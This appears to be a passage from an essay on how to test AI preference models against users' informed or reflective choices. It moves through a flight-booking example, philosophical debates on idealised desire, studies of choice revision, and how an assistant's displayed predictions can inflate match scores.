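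In 1988, David Velleman raised a different difficulty for Brandt. The same fact can be represented in many ways that are all accurate and vivid but affect desire differently. A tester could describe a nine-hour layover as 540 minutes, show the user a photograph of people asleep on a terminal floor, or show her a map of an airport with showers and a good bookshop. She might reject the $310 ticket after seeing the photograph and take it after seeing the map. There is no rule for deciding which representation is the proper one, so "what she would want if she vividly knew the facts" may have no single answer. The tester can reduce this problem by presenting each fact in several ways, because choices that stay the same under all of them are better evidence than choices made after only one.

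Defenders have offered several replies. In one, which Gwern summarises, Stephen Campbell has the ideal self compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argues that the ideal self doesn't have to live the lives, because knowing the facts about them is enough. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objections entirely.

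Murphy's suggestion works well for flights. To choose among three tickets, the user needs to know about the bag fee and any change of airport, and to remember what a long layover is like, but she doesn't need to have lived a very different life. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are much stronger when the choice would change who she is, such as emigrating or having a child. A test of a preference model against informed choices is therefore easier to interpret for an assistant that books travel than for one that gives career advice.

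### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles philosophers who hold that a person's desires make things good for her to correct those desires. He compares the correction to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be correct and charging the battery wouldn't improve accuracy. These philosophers therefore can't say that informed desires are more accurate, since that would mean something was good for her independently of what she desires. Without that explanation, Enoch argues, the correction looks like a device for getting more plausible results.

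Sobel answers with an analogy to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order, so that they react to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste. The tester has no answer in mind and may not even know which flavour is in which cup. Information similarly ensures that a person's desire responds to the option itself and not to a false belief about it. If the user wants the $345 ticket because she mistakenly thinks it includes a checked bag, her desire is, in a sense, not for the ticket as it is.

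Enoch also argues that the reasons for basing a person's good on her desires favour her actual desires over idealised ones. Railton, for example, wanted an account on which nobody's good is alien to them, but what a person would want if perfectly informed might seem as alien to her as a stranger's wishes. Sobel points out that people don't feel alienated when a parent says "try it, you might like it", or when they ask a local where to eat. Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and according to Sobel this exception covers many of the best-known defenders of idealisation.

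Sobel's reply is convincing for false beliefs about the options. It is less convincing for the other things that idealisers want to correct, such as weakness of will or a conflict between two values. The user can know everything about all three tickets and still be torn between thrift and comfort.

The dispute affects what a tester should do. If Sobel is right, the tester should correct the user's false beliefs about the tickets before recording her answer, which requires no theory of her ideal self. If Enoch is right, anyone who thinks her desires determine what is good for her should test the model against what she wants now. Enoch thinks that some things are worth wanting regardless of what people desire. If so, even her fully informed choices would be only evidence of what is good for her, and a model that predicted them would have predicted only that evidence.

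### When the order of two arguments decides

Suppose the user has all the facts and now thinks about how much an hour of waiting is worth to her. Call this amount $v$. Each ticket then has a total cost:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{price} + v \times \text{hours of waiting}.$$

She starts by valuing her time at $25 an hour, then considers two arguments. One is that an hour is worth the $50 she earns in it. The other is that she would happily spend those hours reading a novel anyway, so waiting costs her only about $3 an hour.

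| Value of an hour | $310, nine-hour layover | $345, two-hour layover | $420, direct | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (at the start) | $535 | $395 | $420 | $345 |
| $50 (earnings) | $760 | $445 | $420 | $420 |
| $3 (novel) | $337 | $351 | $420 | $310 |

Like most people, she takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion isn't too far from what she already thinks. Say she adopts a new figure if it is within $30 of her current one, and otherwise dismisses the argument as absurd. If she hears the earnings argument first, she moves from $25 to $50. The novel argument's figure of $3 is now $47 below hers, so she dismisses it and flies direct. If she hears the novel argument first, she moves to $3, dismisses the earnings argument and takes the nine-hour layover. Going through the arguments again changes nothing in either case. She has the same information and hears the same arguments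 both times, but her final rankings of the tickets are exact opposites.

The order would matter even if she didn't dismiss distant conclusions. If she accepted every argument in full, she would end up with the conclusion of the last one she heard, and the two orders would swap results. She could instead hear both arguments before changing her figure and average their conclusions to get $26.50, which leads to the $345 ticket in either order. But a third argument for $3 would then lower her figure to about $19, even if it only reworded the second. Many philosophers who favour idealisation accept that the order of learning might affect which preferences a person ends up with. The example also shows that different reasonable ways of weighing arguments can give different results even when the order is fixed.

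More facts about flights won't settle which procedure defines the user's idealised preference. Yudkowsky's approach lets the person's own wishes about the extrapolation guide it, but the user may have no settled wish about how to weigh arguments, or may have one that she would regret. Appealing to what she would wish if she were better informed is circular, because that depends on how she becomes better informed. Requiring that she approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much either, because a victim of successful brainwashing would also approve of it.

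The defenders' best hope is that reasonable procedures mostly agree. Nobody has shown that they do, but they don't have to agree on everything. We can say that one ticket is definitely better for her than another if every reasonable procedure ranks it higher, and that otherwise the matter is open. In the example, this leaves the order of the three tickets entirely open but rules out a fourth that costs $430 and has a nine-hour layover, because it is worse than the others at both $3 and $50. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* defends this kind of partial answer by arguing that a good theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two nearly identical heads.

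On this view, a developer should score the preference model on whether it predicts the answer when the procedures agree and flags that there is no correct prediction when they disagree, so that the assistant can ask the user. If the procedures disagree about her flight, a 95% probability that she would want the direct one on reflection is a mistake, even if she then books it.

### One-step hypotheticals

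The difficulties increase as the ideal self becomes less like the real one. Some AI alignment researchers therefore propose staying much closer to the real self by using one-step hypotheticals. These are questions about what a person would judge after one short, specified intervention, such as a question from a friend or an email that raises something new.

In the formal version, $h$ is the intervention and

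$$f(h) = (M, J).$$

Here $M$ is the mental model the intervention brings to mind, meaning the features of the situation that the person thinks about. $J$ is her judgement within that model. It compares two states of affairs. Its sign shows which one she prefers, and its size shows how strongly. For example, $h$ might be the message "the $345 fare doesn't include your bag, which costs $90". $M$ then includes the bag fee, and $J$ favours the direct flight, though not strongly, since that flight is now only $15 cheaper.

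To keep the person from changing much, the intervention has to be brief and the first within some period, such as a week. This is meant to capture her initial reaction to an issue, even one she has never considered, before an AI system has had time to influence her. Following the second condition strictly makes testing slow. With a one-week period, one user provides one answer a week, so 20 held-out answers take 20 weeks. A tester could save time by treating questions on unrelated subjects as separate, or by asking many similar users one question each, but both methods add assumptions.

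One-step hypotheticals can still produce contradictory answers. The user picks the direct flight after hearing only the earnings argument, and the nine-hour layover after hearing only the novel argument. Such contradictions are expected under the proposal, which treats the pattern of answers as information. Reconciling them is left for later, whereas a full idealisation requires reconciling them before it can give any answer.

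In return, a preference model can take a proper test. The tester names the intervention, the model predicts the judgement, and the user supplies it. If 17 of 20 predictions are right, the developer can claim that the model predicts how this user responds to a single new fact or argument of the kinds tested, 85% of the time. That is a modest claim, but the developer can check it. (Strictly, the proposal concerns what she would think, and the tester only records what she says.)

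The results also depend on which interventions the tester includes. If many of them are stories about exhausted travellers, a person will appear to prefer direct flights. Some mistakes also take more than one step to correct. A person choosing a pension may need to understand inflation first, then fees, then how long she is likely to live, and if she learns about only one of these, she could make a worse choice than her original one.

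### Preferences made in deliberation

All of this assumes that the user has an idealised preference, or at least part of one, before anyone works it out. On a rival view, she forms the preference partly by deliberating, so there is nothing fixed to predict beforehand. This fits the psychological evidence that people construct some preferences when asked, but it also applies to careful reflection, not just quick answers.

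Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layers of short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values, which change over time and take shape through interaction. At the airport, the user may want to get home, aim to save money, think of herself as someone who doesn't waste it, and value time with her family. These can favour different tickets. Kanwal and Tran conclude that matching current preferences is not enough, and that developers also have to consider how an AI system's actions affect how those preferences develop and whether the person would endorse the result.

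On a more radical version of the view, an idealised self has no automatic authority. Suppose the user learned that, after a year of perfect reflection, she would refuse to fly anything but first class. She could treat this as advice, or as a warning against thinking too much about travel. The forecast is one more fact for her to consider, and she still has to decide what to do.

Railton offers a partial reply. He considers a fool who has never wanted a reflective life but comes to want one after learning what it is like. Railton argues that the information could have this effect only if it engaged some feeling the fool already had, so deliberation doesn't create desires out of nothing. But the user in the example had some feelings that the earnings argument could engage and others that the novel argument could. Railton's point therefore limits the conclusions she could reach by reflecting,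 but doesn't determine which one she reaches.

The view that a person has no idealised preference until she decides is most plausible for close or unfamiliar choices, such as how much of her savings a user should spend on travel before she turns 40. A test could still show that the model forecasts these choices well. Suppose 100 users start from the same position and each talks it over with a friend. Depending on how the conversation goes, 60 decide to spend more on travel and 40 decide to spend less. The best possible model gives each user a 60% probability of deciding to spend more, and is well calibrated. But its forecast doesn't reveal what any of these users wanted all along, because if the view is correct, there was no answer to that question until they decided.

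### Whether preferences are the right target

Other critics accept that people have preferences but deny that an assistant should aim to satisfy them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a preference ranking mixes a person's values with everything else that affects her choices, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Similarly, one traveller might fly direct to be home for her daughter's bedtime, and another because colleagues mock anyone who takes the slow route. A preference model fitted to their bookings could give them identical weights.

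Idealisation is supposed to separate these cases. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such correction relies on a standard from outside the theory of preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice unreliable, and a preference ranking doesn't specify either. Even choosing which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about requires some idea of what is worth caring about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a tester has to recognise that a choice between honesty and kindness is a good question. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that nobody can infer preferences without normative assumptions, but Edelman and colleagues draw a different lesson from this, which is to build the assumptions into the representation openly.

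They call the result a thick model of value. It would record why a person cares about something and how her values support one another, for instance, that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. It would also separate what most people would recognise as a value from a passing taste. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant works out that she means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

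*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good travel agent, for example, tells a client when an itinerary involves a change of airport and checks with them before buying a nonrefundable ticket. The agent owes this to every client, whatever their preferences about layovers.

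The criticism of rankings is sound, but preferences still matter. A travel assistant has to get much of the user's taste right. If she likes a window seat, the assistant should book her one, and it would be strange to ask which of her values the window serves. A thick model also needs someone to decide what counts as a value and what is mere pressure. The traveller whose colleagues mock slow routes may care a lot about their respect, and an assistant that ignored this would be overruling her.

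If Edelman and colleagues are right, a match rate on tickets can't show that a model represents what the user values. As with the two rules that fitted the same work trips, the tester needs a trip on which the possible reasons lead to different choices, such as one the mother takes while her daughter is away at summer camp. If the standards of the role matter instead, the tester has to examine how the assistant behaves, because it could predict every ticket she would have chosen without mentioning the second airport or asking before it spent the money.

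## Testing against choices made after reflection

Reflective choices, which a user makes after extra time or information, are slow to collect, so developers usually have only the user's stated choices. Simple arithmetic shows how much a model's match with the stated choices implies about its match with the reflective ones.

### What one match rate implies about the other

Suppose the tester shows the user 100 pairs of tickets. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the model's prediction matches her first answer, and $s$ the share on which her first answer matches her answer after reflection. The prediction matches her answer after reflection either when it matches her first answer and she keeps that answer, or when it misses her first answer and she switches to the other ticket, which must be the one the model predicted because each pair has only two.

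Let $x$ be the share of pairs where the model misses and she changes her mind. The model misses on $1-a$ of all pairs and she changes on $1-s$, so the share with neither a miss nor a change is $a + s - 1 + x$. Adding the pairs with both gives the match rate with her reflective choices:

$$r = a + s - 1 + 2x.$$

The overlap $x$ can't be larger than either $1-a$ or $1-s$, and it can't be smaller than 0 or $1-a-s$. These limits give

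$$|a+s-1| \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1-|a-s|.$$

For example, when $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, the model misses 10 of her 100 first answers, and she changes 20 of the 100 on reflection. The model matches 70 of her reflective choices if none of its misses fall on pairs where she changes her mind, and 90 if all 10 do. The table shows the range for other models when $s$ stays at 0.8.

| Match with stated choices ($a$) | Lowest match with reflective choices | Match if misses and changes are unrelated | Highest match with reflective choices |
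|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model that predicts every first answer correctly gets exactly 80% of her reflective choices right, the ones she didn't change. The 90% model does better than this if more than half of its ten misses fall on pairs where she changes her mind. With six such misses, it scores 82%. A model can therefore be worse at predicting her reflective choices even though it is better at predicting her stated ones, as with the two models that handled the change of airport in London differently.

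That doesn't make a low match rate a good sign. The third column shows that a model does worse on both kinds of choice when its misses are unrelated to the user's changes of mind. A developer needs some reason to expect the model to miss on the choices the user will change, such as that the model had read the baggage rules and she hadn't.

With three or more tickets to choose from, the limits stay the same whenever $a + s$ is at least 1, but the upper limit is harder to reach because the model has to predict which of the other tickets she will switch to.

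### Revising choices that break a rule

To use these limits, the developer needs an estimate of $s$. The closest evidence comes from economists who let people reconsider choices that conflict with each other or with a general rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They used six rules from decision theory, such as the rule that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. (The flight user broke this rule when she took the $345 ticket from three but the $420 ticket from two.) The experiment had three stages:

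1. Participants saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles in place of lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because earlier studies found that people broke the rules on them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

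Any decision, original or revised, could determine a participant's payment. Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time. Those who accepted a rule later broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. So a person can sincerely want to follow a rule and still be no more likely to follow it, and an assistant that treats "always buy the cheapest" as a forecast may predict the user's choices wrongly.

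The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Few people accepted these opposite rules, and those who did also saw where their choices conflicted with them.

| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
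| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or changed choices without removing the conflict | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The rate varied a lot between rules. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing an option, but only 29% of conflicts with the rule against picking a lottery that is worse in every respect. This rule had been the most popular of the six, so many people may not have seen how their choices broke it.

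Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. For only two rules, they found clear evidence that people revised their choices more readily for the standard rule than for its opposite: the rule about removing an option, and transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C). A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about removing an option, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, leaving a choice unchanged after reflection is weak evidence that the person endorses it, because she may not have understood the problem.

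### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between safer and riskier retirement investments. The same investments appeared in seven formats. One format showed two successive 50% chances, while another combined them into a single 25% chance. When a student chose the safer plan in one format and the riskier plan in another, the student saw both answers on a computer, with a question about whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one answer, both or neither. In a separate step, students whose choices were circular (such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A) could rank the options.

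The main results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They revised their answers towards consistency in 46.0% of conflicts. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, the share of comparisons in conflict fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

One kind of conflict didn't decline. Some students made different choices late in an investment plan depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe alternative, which standard theory treats as irrelevant. The rate of these conflicts was 13.9% at the start of the study and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really care about what they gave up. For a flight assistant, a difference between choices that remains after the user reflects on it is more likely to be a preference than one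 that disappears as soon as the user notices it.

Someone who resolves a conflict hasn't necessarily found out what she wants, since she could resolve it one way today and the other way next month. The researchers therefore compared answers across the two sessions. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, first answers agreed in 72.5% of cases and reconsidered answers in 77.7%. This increase suggests that reflection moved people towards something stable. But reflective choices evidently have a self-consistency ceiling too, and here it was only about five points higher than the ceiling for first answers.

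A question format that got the considered answer at once would let a developer avoid all this. Benjamin and colleagues looked for one among their seven formats and didn't find it. They were surprised that students didn't even tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler formats.

### From revision rates to $s$

The 46% is a share of conflicts, and most choices weren't in conflict, so people change far fewer than half their choices on reflection. As a rough calculation from the retirement figures, if 22.4% of pairs conflict and people resolve 46% of those by changing one of the two answers, they change an answer in about 10% of pairs. That is about 5% of all answers, so $s$ is about 0.95. A model that matched 90% of stated choices would then match between 85% and 95% of reflective ones.

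This calculation assumes each answer belongs to only one pair, though many of the students' answers belonged to two, and it covers only one round of revision. More importantly, the procedure can't detect consistent but uninformed answers. If the user always picks the $345 ticket because she doesn't know about the $90 bag fee, her answers don't conflict, and nobody prompts her to reconsider. Telling her about the fee might change far more than 5% of her choices. A developer can't look up a general value of $s$, because it depends on the choices, the person and the kind of reflection.

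### Revising to please the experimenter

People may also revise their choices because they think the researcher wants them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching". A person who has just been shown that her answers conflict may feel corrected, even if the wording is neutral.

The opposite rules in the Ohio experiment help to measure this pressure. People who had accepted one of these rules changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts, so a fair part of the 47% could come from people misunderstanding a rule or following it because it is on the screen. People who accept a strange rule may be unusual, but the gap was similar among those who had accepted both a rule and its opposite (40% for the rule against 19% for its opposite).

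In a second, online experiment, the gap disappeared. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on the independence rule, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. The researchers point to lower attention online, and the rule is hard. Still, we would expect this result if the revisions had nothing to do with the rule's merits. People with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices than to drop the standard rule, while people with higher scores did each about equally often. This counts against assuming that a revised choice is more thoughtful than the original.

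The retirement study used a different check, in which the computer prompted students about half the time to reconsider two answers that already agreed. Students changed these answers in only 1.9% of cases, so they clearly weren't changing answers just because they were prompted. But this check can't rule out that students revised conflicting answers to look consistent, because answers that already agree have no inconsistency to remove. In 45.7% of their explanations for revising, students said the first choice had been a mistake, and in 38.4% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In only about 1% did they say they had done what the experimenters seemed to want, although people may not notice or admit this.

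Benjamin and colleagues identify two flaws in their own wording. First, the screen told students that they chose one option in one question "but" the other option elsewhere, which hints at an error. The researchers now recommend "and". A flight assistant that says "You asked for the cheapest, but you picked the direct flight" gives the same hint. Second, the matching options had the same letters in different formats, which may have suggested that the answers ought to match.

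### Predicting a considered judgement

The researchers who ran these experiments measured how people revise their choices but didn't try to predict the revisions. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues worked on the more general problem of predicting judgements that take people a long time to reach. They collected quick and slower judgements about rough numerical estimates and the truth of political statements, and tested whether plentiful quick judgements could help an algorithm predict the scarce slow ones. They reported that their dataset had serious limitations. Their questions also had correct answers, so an algorithm could predict the slow judgements partly by working out the truth, which often isn't possible for a choice between two tickets because neither is the correct answer.

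More recent work uses a language model to guide the reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns one person's standard for judging how an AI agent behaves. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples in a small world divided into four orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. Each person first commented on a few varied examples. The system, which ran on GPT-3.5, suggested features the person might be using and others they might consider, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. After the person responded, the system asked about the example it was least certain how to classify. It used the whole conversation to judge new examples on the person's behalf. In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option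 harms someone.

The table compares the system with a version that held no reflective dialogue but saw examples and comments chosen in the same way. It also compares the system with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person. The scores for respect are balanced, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| | Reflective dialogue | Examples without dialogue | Network trained on one person | Network trained on everyone |
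|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect in the orchards | 68% | 59% | 59% | 48% |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 79% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the language model's predictions in both studies, though the second study was very small. It did best when people disagreed about what counted as respect and there was little data about each of them. For the car, where people agreed more, the ordinary networks did much better than the dialogue, although they had 30 examples per person and it had only six.

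In one sense, this shows that the system can predict reflective judgements, because participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue had made them think. But they hadn't labelled those examples beforehand, so there is no way to tell which judgements the reflection changed, or whether the system predicted the changed ones any better. Several participants also revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, so part of the improvement could come from the system steering people towards features it had already written down.

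People can also reconsider after living with a decision. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again after they seem to have acted on it. In one scenario, a student gets travel suggestions from a chatbot, and her booking confirmation email triggers the second rating. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and reconsidered 71 of 182 conversations. Their ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to actions such as checking other sources, not just to the passing of time.

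These results are only suggestive because they come from eight people, and the ratings are of a chatbot's answers rather than choices between options. But the method would suit a flight assistant. It could ask the user which ticket she would pick now, once after she books and again after she lands, and compare her answers with a prediction it made before the first question.

### A test that the evidence supports

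A fair test has to separate predicting the user's reflective choices from repeating her first answers. It also has to separate the effects of reflection from ordinary wavering. (In the study of life stories, people who chose again after four weeks agreed with themselves only 74% of the time, and nobody had asked them to reflect in between.) The following design does both:

1. The user picks a ticket from each of 200 lists of three.
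2. The model receives the lists and her picks, and predicts what she would pick from each list after reflection. The tester stores the predictions where neither she nor the person guiding the reflection can see them.
3. The tester divides the lists at random into two halves. For one half, she gets time, facts and a chance to compare her answers. For the other half, she just answers again after the same interval.
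4. The tester scores the predictions for the first half, reporting the choices she changed separately from the ones she kept.

Suppose she changes 20 of the 100 choices she reflects on, and the model had predicted 15 changes. In those 15 cases, she switches to the predicted ticket 10 times, switches to a different ticket twice, and keeps her first choice 3 times.

| Predictor | Correct on the 20 changed choices | Correct on the 80 unchanged choices | Overall match rate |
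|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no change | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| The model | 10 | 77 | 87% |

The overall match rates differ by only seven points because most of the choices can be predicted without knowing how she reflects. The column for changed choices is much more informative.

However, the tester can't score the model only on the changed choices. A predictor that always predicted a change would get some of those 20 right and all 80 of the others wrong. If each list had only two tickets, it would get all 20 right, because she would have only one other ticket to switch to. The tester should therefore use lists of at least three tickets and also report how often the model predicts a change that doesn't happen.

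The second half of the lists shows how much of the change is wavering. If she changes eight of those 100 choices without help, roughly eight of the 20 changes in the first half would probably have happened anyway. That leaves about 12 for a model to predict, so getting ten right would be impressive.

Twenty changes is a small sample, and with ten correct, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. If she changed only 5% of her choices, as in the rough calculation from the retirement study, she would have to reflect on 400 lists to produce 20 changes, which few users would put up with. The tester could combine results from many users, or select lists that are likely to change people's minds, as the Ohio researchers did with lotteries. Selecting lists makes the test more efficient, but the share of choices that change would then be a poor guide to how often she changes her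 mind about ordinary trips.

### Using more than one kind of reflection

The model in this test might have learned only how the user responds to one procedure, so the tester should run several. Benjamin and colleagues review four kinds that researchers have used, and each has an equivalent for flights:

- People make the same choice again or revise it. The user looks at the three tickets a second time.
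- They write down their reasons before choosing. She explains what matters on this trip.
- They read a general principle, or arguments for and against it. She reads a case for saving money and a case for saving time.
- They see two descriptions of the same choice together. She sees the layover both as seven extra hours and as a saving of $5 an hour.

In an experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto that the review describes, people could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Adding an inferior option influenced their first choices but not their final ones. A delay that short might therefore be enough to undo the effect of listing a useless $450 direct flight beside the $420 one.

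The procedures sometimes give different results, as they did for the independence rule. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the rule, and the participants found the argument against it more convincing. The Ohio experiment presented the rule without a counterargument, and people who resolved a conflict between their choices and the rule changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the missing counterargument explains much of the difference. Writing down reasons helps people with some problems but makes them worse at others, including choices that depend on feelings.

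Ideally, the tester would repeat the test using different but similar lists for each procedure, and would also put a few lists through every procedure, weeks apart. If the user chooses the same ticket from a list every time, that ticket is a good target for the model to predict. If the choice depends on the procedure, or on the order of the arguments within it, there is no single correct prediction, and the tester shouldn't pick the version that gives the model its best score.

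Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, discusses a similar proposal, to measure whether someone's preference stays stable when software presents the decision in different ways. He objects that this covers only a short period. Someone can make the same choice under every presentation this week and decide at seventy that it was wrong. He also tested prompts for reflection on two AI agents choosing a car, but he had programmed one with a bias towards luxury, so the result isn't evidence about people.

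### Choices that nobody reconsiders

Nagaraj's objection is less serious for a flight, because by the next morning the user knows how the layover went. It is much more serious for a pension or a move abroad, where the results take decades, longer than any developer can wait for a test result. By then, the choice has also shaped the user, and she may be glad of it partly for that reason.

Reflection in an experiment also has to stop at some point. After eight rounds over two sessions, only about a third of the returning students had removed every conflict between formats, and the number of conflicts was still falling. Benjamin and colleagues don't know whether more rounds would have removed more conflicts. They haven't shown that reconsidered choices are closer to what people really want, and suggest checking whether people later act on those choices in real life.

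Some choices, such as whether to take a voucher when an airline cancels a flight, leave no time for reflection. The tester can show the user the same offer at home a week later and give her an hour to think about it. Her answer is then a reflective choice, but she makes it after a good night's sleep, with no connection to miss and nobody waiting for her. To use her answer to test what the assistant did at the airport, the tester has to assume that these differences don't affect her choice, or estimate how much they do.

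## When the assistant changes the answers it is tested on

The tests described so far assume that the assistant predicts the user's choices without affecting them. An assistant in daily use can affect them in two ways. It may show the user its prediction ("You'd probably take the direct flight"), and she may agree because it sounds reasonable. Or, after a year of seeing direct flights at the top of every list the assistant gives her, she may come to want them. In either case, her answers match the model's predictions partly because the assistant has influenced them.

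A short formula shows how much the first effect can inflate a score. Let $a$ be the share of trips on which the model predicts the ticket she would have picked unprompted, and $c$ the chance that she accepts a prediction when she would have picked something else. If she sees each prediction before answering, the match rate is

$$m = a + (1-a)\,c.$$

A model with $a = 0.6$ scores 80% if the user accepts half of its mistakes. A program that picks one of three tickets at random scores 67% with the same user.

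### A preferred profile that predicts no better

Endorsement is a user's approval of the model's description of her, or of its prediction, after she has seen it. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured endorsement and accuracy separately in their experiments on films and moral dilemmas. Their method, weights to words, first uses a program to turn each option's description into 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are far too few to fit a weight to each number, so the method relies on named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. A language model generated reasons for choosing each option in 100 pairs and condensed them into these dimensions. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores. A regression then finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces each dimension's scores.

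The researchers then fitted ten weights, one per dimension, to each person's 20 choices. The 450 people who read dilemmas chose the action they found more ethical or understandable, and the 449 in the film experiment chose what they would rather watch right now. To measure accuracy, they fitted the model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every choice.

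About a third of each group (153 people with dilemmas, 152 with films) only made choices. For them, the named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than ten random combinations of the same numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten unnamed combinations along which the options vary most. The named dimensions did better than these for dilemmas but only about as well for films, where the names made the profile readable but not more accurate.

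The other participants also saw three statements about themselves with each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Some could affirm or remove each statement, while others could change its strength on a five-step scale. The researchers compared a model that used this feedback with one fitted to the same person's choices alone. At the end, participants compared the two resulting profiles on a six-point scale. Positive numbers in the last column mean that they favoured the profile that used their feedback.

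| Task and type of feedback | People | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the strength | 151 | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, change the strength | 146 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

In the third row, people clearly preferred a profile that predicted their choices no better. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, though each person rated only one prediction from each model. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, so even a one-point gain is unlikely.

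The table also overstates the accuracy of the profiles that people saw. The researchers produced those profiles with settings fixed in advance, but calculated the table's figures with settings tuned after the experiment. With the original settings, neither kind of feedback significantly improved the predictions for films (+0.1 and +0.5 points). Both film groups therefore preferred profiles that had not been shown to be more accurate.

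Participants may have preferred the edited profiles because they recognised their own answers, since those profiles drew on statements they had approved minutes earlier. They may also have been right to prefer the edited profiles. Someone who loves slow historical dramas can still want a comedy tonight, and a profile that recorded the general taste would miss that choice. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If the flight user deletes "dislikes early starts" from her profile but keeps booking the 11 a.m. flight, she may be describing the traveller she would like to be.

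Feedback helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more. An assistant therefore has the most to gain from showing a profile to a new user, but it also has the fewest bookings to check her edits against.

### Why people accept wrong descriptions

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same profile, presented as if it were individual. Much of the text came from an astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. The statements were vague and flattering enough to suit almost anyone, and psychologists now call people's willingness to accept them the Forer or Barnum effect. "You look for good value but will pay for comfort when it matters" would probably please most travellers, but it wouldn't help an assistant choose between a $345 option and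 a $420 one.

People can also accept a specific description that is false. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. In a later study of moral opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

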